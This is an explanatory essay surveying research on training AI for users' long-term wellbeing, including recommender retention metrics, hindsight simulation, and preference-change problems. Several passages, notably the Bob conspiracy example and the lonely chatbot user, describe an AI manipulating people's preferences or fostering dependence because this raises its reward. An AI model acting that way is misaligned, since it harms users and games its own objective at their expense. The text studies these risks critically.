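Most advice has consequences that can't be found in a product table. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate some of these consequences for society as a whole. A language model lists events that might follow from a piece of advice, then events that might follow from those. It estimates how likely and how serious each event is, and whether it would take days, months or years. The system then identifies groups who would be affected, such as small business owners, and describes their likely concerns. Finally, a model rewrites the advice to address these concerns, and further training teaches it to prefer the rewritten version.

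The method improved results by more than 20% on a new test of 100 prompts that seem harmless but could lead to harm. Its answers also won an average of more than 70% of comparisons with strong alternatives on existing safety tests. These results don't establish that the forecasts are accurate, because a model may give more careful advice after reading a list of possible disasters even if most of them would never happen.

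Sun and colleagues stress that the model predicting events doesn't have to share human values. They treat this as an advantage because engineers can use an accurate forecaster without first giving it good values. The system applies human values when it looks for harm to people and rewrites the advice to reduce it.

Medicine has a clearer standard of success. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that practised interviewing simulated psychiatric patients, with rewards based on clinical guidelines for a good assessment. The simulated patients revealed important facts only if the model built rapport and asked the right questions. After training, the model missed fewer warning signs, made fewer unsafe recommendations and was less likely to underestimate how urgently someone needed help. It still failed in some cases where a patient hid an acute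 risk behind a harmless complaint. It is not yet known whether the training would also help a model build a good relationship with a patient over many sessions.

Developers of everyday chatbots have no such guidelines to borrow. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They say designers of such a mode must choose when to measure well-being, whose interests the mode represents and what role the assistant plays. Simulation could help designers compare the results of these choices, but they would need to have made some of the choices already to judge which result is best.

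### Counting how often people come back

Companies that recommend videos, pictures and music started training systems on delayed outcomes long before chatbots became common. Early recommender systems were designed to maximise clicks, views and likes. According to Denton and colleagues, researchers and companies later realised that these measures often diverged from users' longer-term interests, and began to optimise for "long-term value". But they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, known as retention.

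Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, is a recent example. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the ideal objective for each user like this:

> expected score = E[Σₜ γᵗ · Rₜ]

Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back and stays active within a set period after a recommendation, and 0 otherwise. Apart from this reward, the formula is the same as the one for an agent that values happiness.

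Wang and colleagues face the credit assignment problem that interested Hibbard. A user may return next week for many reasons, and it is hard to know which picture helped. They looked for behaviour during a visit that predicts later visits. Users who saved images or explored a subject in depth were more likely to return, while those who skimmed many subjects were less likely to, after adjusting for how much they had seen. When Wang and colleagues added rewards for deeper visits, the site's number of weekly users rose by about 0.1%.

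Longer-term measurement also exposed a mistake. The team had started to penalise images that people opened and closed within a second. The figures for the home page improved at first, but over a longer period, less active users became less engaged and less likely to return. The team shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and a month-long test then showed improvements for both less active and more active users. The longer-term evidence again helped the designers reach their goal of bringing people back.

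Companies have an obvious reason to choose this goal. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), another paper about Pinterest, calls retention an important business objective that drives growth and revenue. Counting visits is also much easier than assessing how well users' lives are going. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio service that predicted on how many of the next 60 days a user would return to something it had recommended.

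Retention can still be a better guide to what people value than clicks are, because people often abandon a service that keeps disappointing them. In the month-long Pinterest test, users also hid and reported fewer images. But someone who can't stop arguing with strangers is likely to return sooner than someone who watched a video on mending a tap and may have no reason to come back the next day.

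*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, directly compared how well two survey questions helped predict whether users of a large social media platform would return the next day. A model that used data on people's behaviour was 78% accurate. Some users were asked how likely they were to return to see more posts like the one they had just been shown, and adding their answers raised the accuracy to 83%. Other users were asked, "Was this video worth your time?", and adding their answers left the accuracy at 78%.

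Answers to the two questions were fairly strongly correlated. But once the company knew how people behaved, their opinion of whether the video had been worth their time did not measurably improve predictions of whether they would return. A system trained only to bring people back would therefore gain little from using that opinion.

In the preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the new question as a way to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the published abstract, they refer instead to whether a recommendation supports "future return to the platform", which more accurately describes what they tested.

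The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes a different definition, under which recommender systems should serve the preferences people have when they think carefully about the future. The best evidence of these preferences would be what users say through settings and controls, followed by sources such as surveys and the accounts they follow. Independent surveys could then show whether many users regret the time they spend on a platform or feel they have lost control of it.

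By this standard, a platform fails the man who argues all night if he wishes he didn't. But if a year on the platform had changed him so that he was proud of his arguments, he would count as a success in a survey of regret.

### When the later self disagrees with the earlier one

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI will do if its actions can change what people want. Standard methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, written R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind. The AI's actions can change θ along with the rest of the world, so the person can judge an action bad on Monday and judge the same action good on Friday.

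The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want to. An AI can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone. Seeing this content scores −100 by his original preferences and 100 by a believer's. Suppose leaving the original Bob alone scores 0, and the AI makes this choice once a day for ten days.

| Whose preferences score each day | Show the content every day | Leave him alone |
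|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is on that day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

The AI can predict everything in this table perfectly, including how much the original Bob would hate the result. It will still turn him into a believer if its designers told it to maximise the sum of his daily satisfaction or his final verdict.

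A longer horizon makes the problem in the second row worse. If the AI looks one day ahead, showing the content scores −100, so it leaves Bob alone. At two days the options tie, and from three days on, changing him scores higher. In the drug-and-walk example, foresight protected the man because the drug's bad effects came later. Here the bad effects come first and the new Bob's satisfaction follows, so foresight gives the AI a reason to change him.

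Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. It applies when a person can have two sets of preferences, the effects of the AI's actions are certain, and a change from one set to the other can't be undone. Suppose the person's long-run average score after the change, judged by their new preferences, would be higher than it could be without the change. An AI that adds up satisfaction as it occurs will make the change, provided its horizon is long enough. If the change loses 1,000 points once and then gains 1 point a day, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 days.

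Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more attention today but makes people distrust later recommendations. An AI that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually reduces the score. Clickbait can reduce it because users end up dissatisfied, whereas in Bob's case the score doesn't fall, because the new Bob is delighted.

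In Bob's case, it seems right for the AI to use his original preferences. But the same table could describe a boy whose parents make him practise the piano. He hates it at first, comes to love it, and is glad as an adult that they insisted. Many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own example, too, a different story can make the influence seem desirable without any change to the mathematics. A judgement about which changes in preferences are legitimate therefore has to come from outside the model.

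Using someone's original preferences can also trap them. In another example, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that follows his original preferences encourages him until he succeeds. Derek then finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps pushing him to write because it still follows the preferences he started with.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count. Each can either lead the AI to influence people in ways that seem wrong or make it too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious options allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. This rule protects Bob, but it would also forbid the piano lessons, because the boy who hates practising would object.

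The third row of the table matters most for hindsight training. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF already resembles it, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. Hindsight simulation protects raters from false beliefs about the outcome, but not from a change in what they want. Liang and colleagues keep the preferences θ fixed in their formulas, which is reasonable for someone who needs a television with 8K resolution and whose need won't change within a few minutes.

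It is much less reasonable for the lonely woman. A world model might simulate a year of nightly conversations, after which the simulated woman rates the chatbot. If the chatbot has taught her to find other people tiresome, she may honestly give it five stars, knowing exactly how the year turned out. This is close to the fault Hibbard found in his own design in 2012. His remedy, letting people rate the future by their present values, belongs in the first row of the table and carries the risk that trapped Derek.

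### Limits on how far an AI may change people

Later work has looked for ways to manage this influence without forbidding it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes what it calls bounded influence. Designers first choose a baseline, an estimate of how a person's preferences would develop under some reference policy. At each step, they measure how far the person's preferences under the AI have moved from that baseline. They limit both the total over a period and the change in any one step.

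Suppose the woman's wish for human company would stay at 7 out of 10 without the chatbot. With it, her wish falls to 6, then 5, then 4 over three months. The differences from the baseline are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If the designers had set a limit of 5 on this total, they would have to change the chatbot.

The proposal would at least slow down a system that was steadily changing its users, and give people time to notice. But measuring a difference from the baseline requires predicting what she would have wanted if her life had gone differently. The limit also applies equally to good and bad changes. A chatbot that helped a recluse enjoy company again, raising his desire for it from 2 to 3, then 4, then 5, would reach the same total of 6 and break the limit.

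A system may also influence people who don't use it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant usually takes a user's current preferences as its target, although people and societies change. It extends the work of Carroll and colleagues from one user to a population, where the effects of alignment also depend on how people are connected and how much they differ. If millions of people became less interested in company, even someone who had never used a chatbot might find it harder to make friends. A baseline for one person would be hard to estimate, because their friends' preferences would be changing too.

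Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. A good teacher changes what students care about, and most students don't feel manipulated. Before the first conversation, a designer could start by asking the woman which changes she would welcome. She might like to become more comfortable on her own, as long as she still wanted to go to choir on Thursdays.
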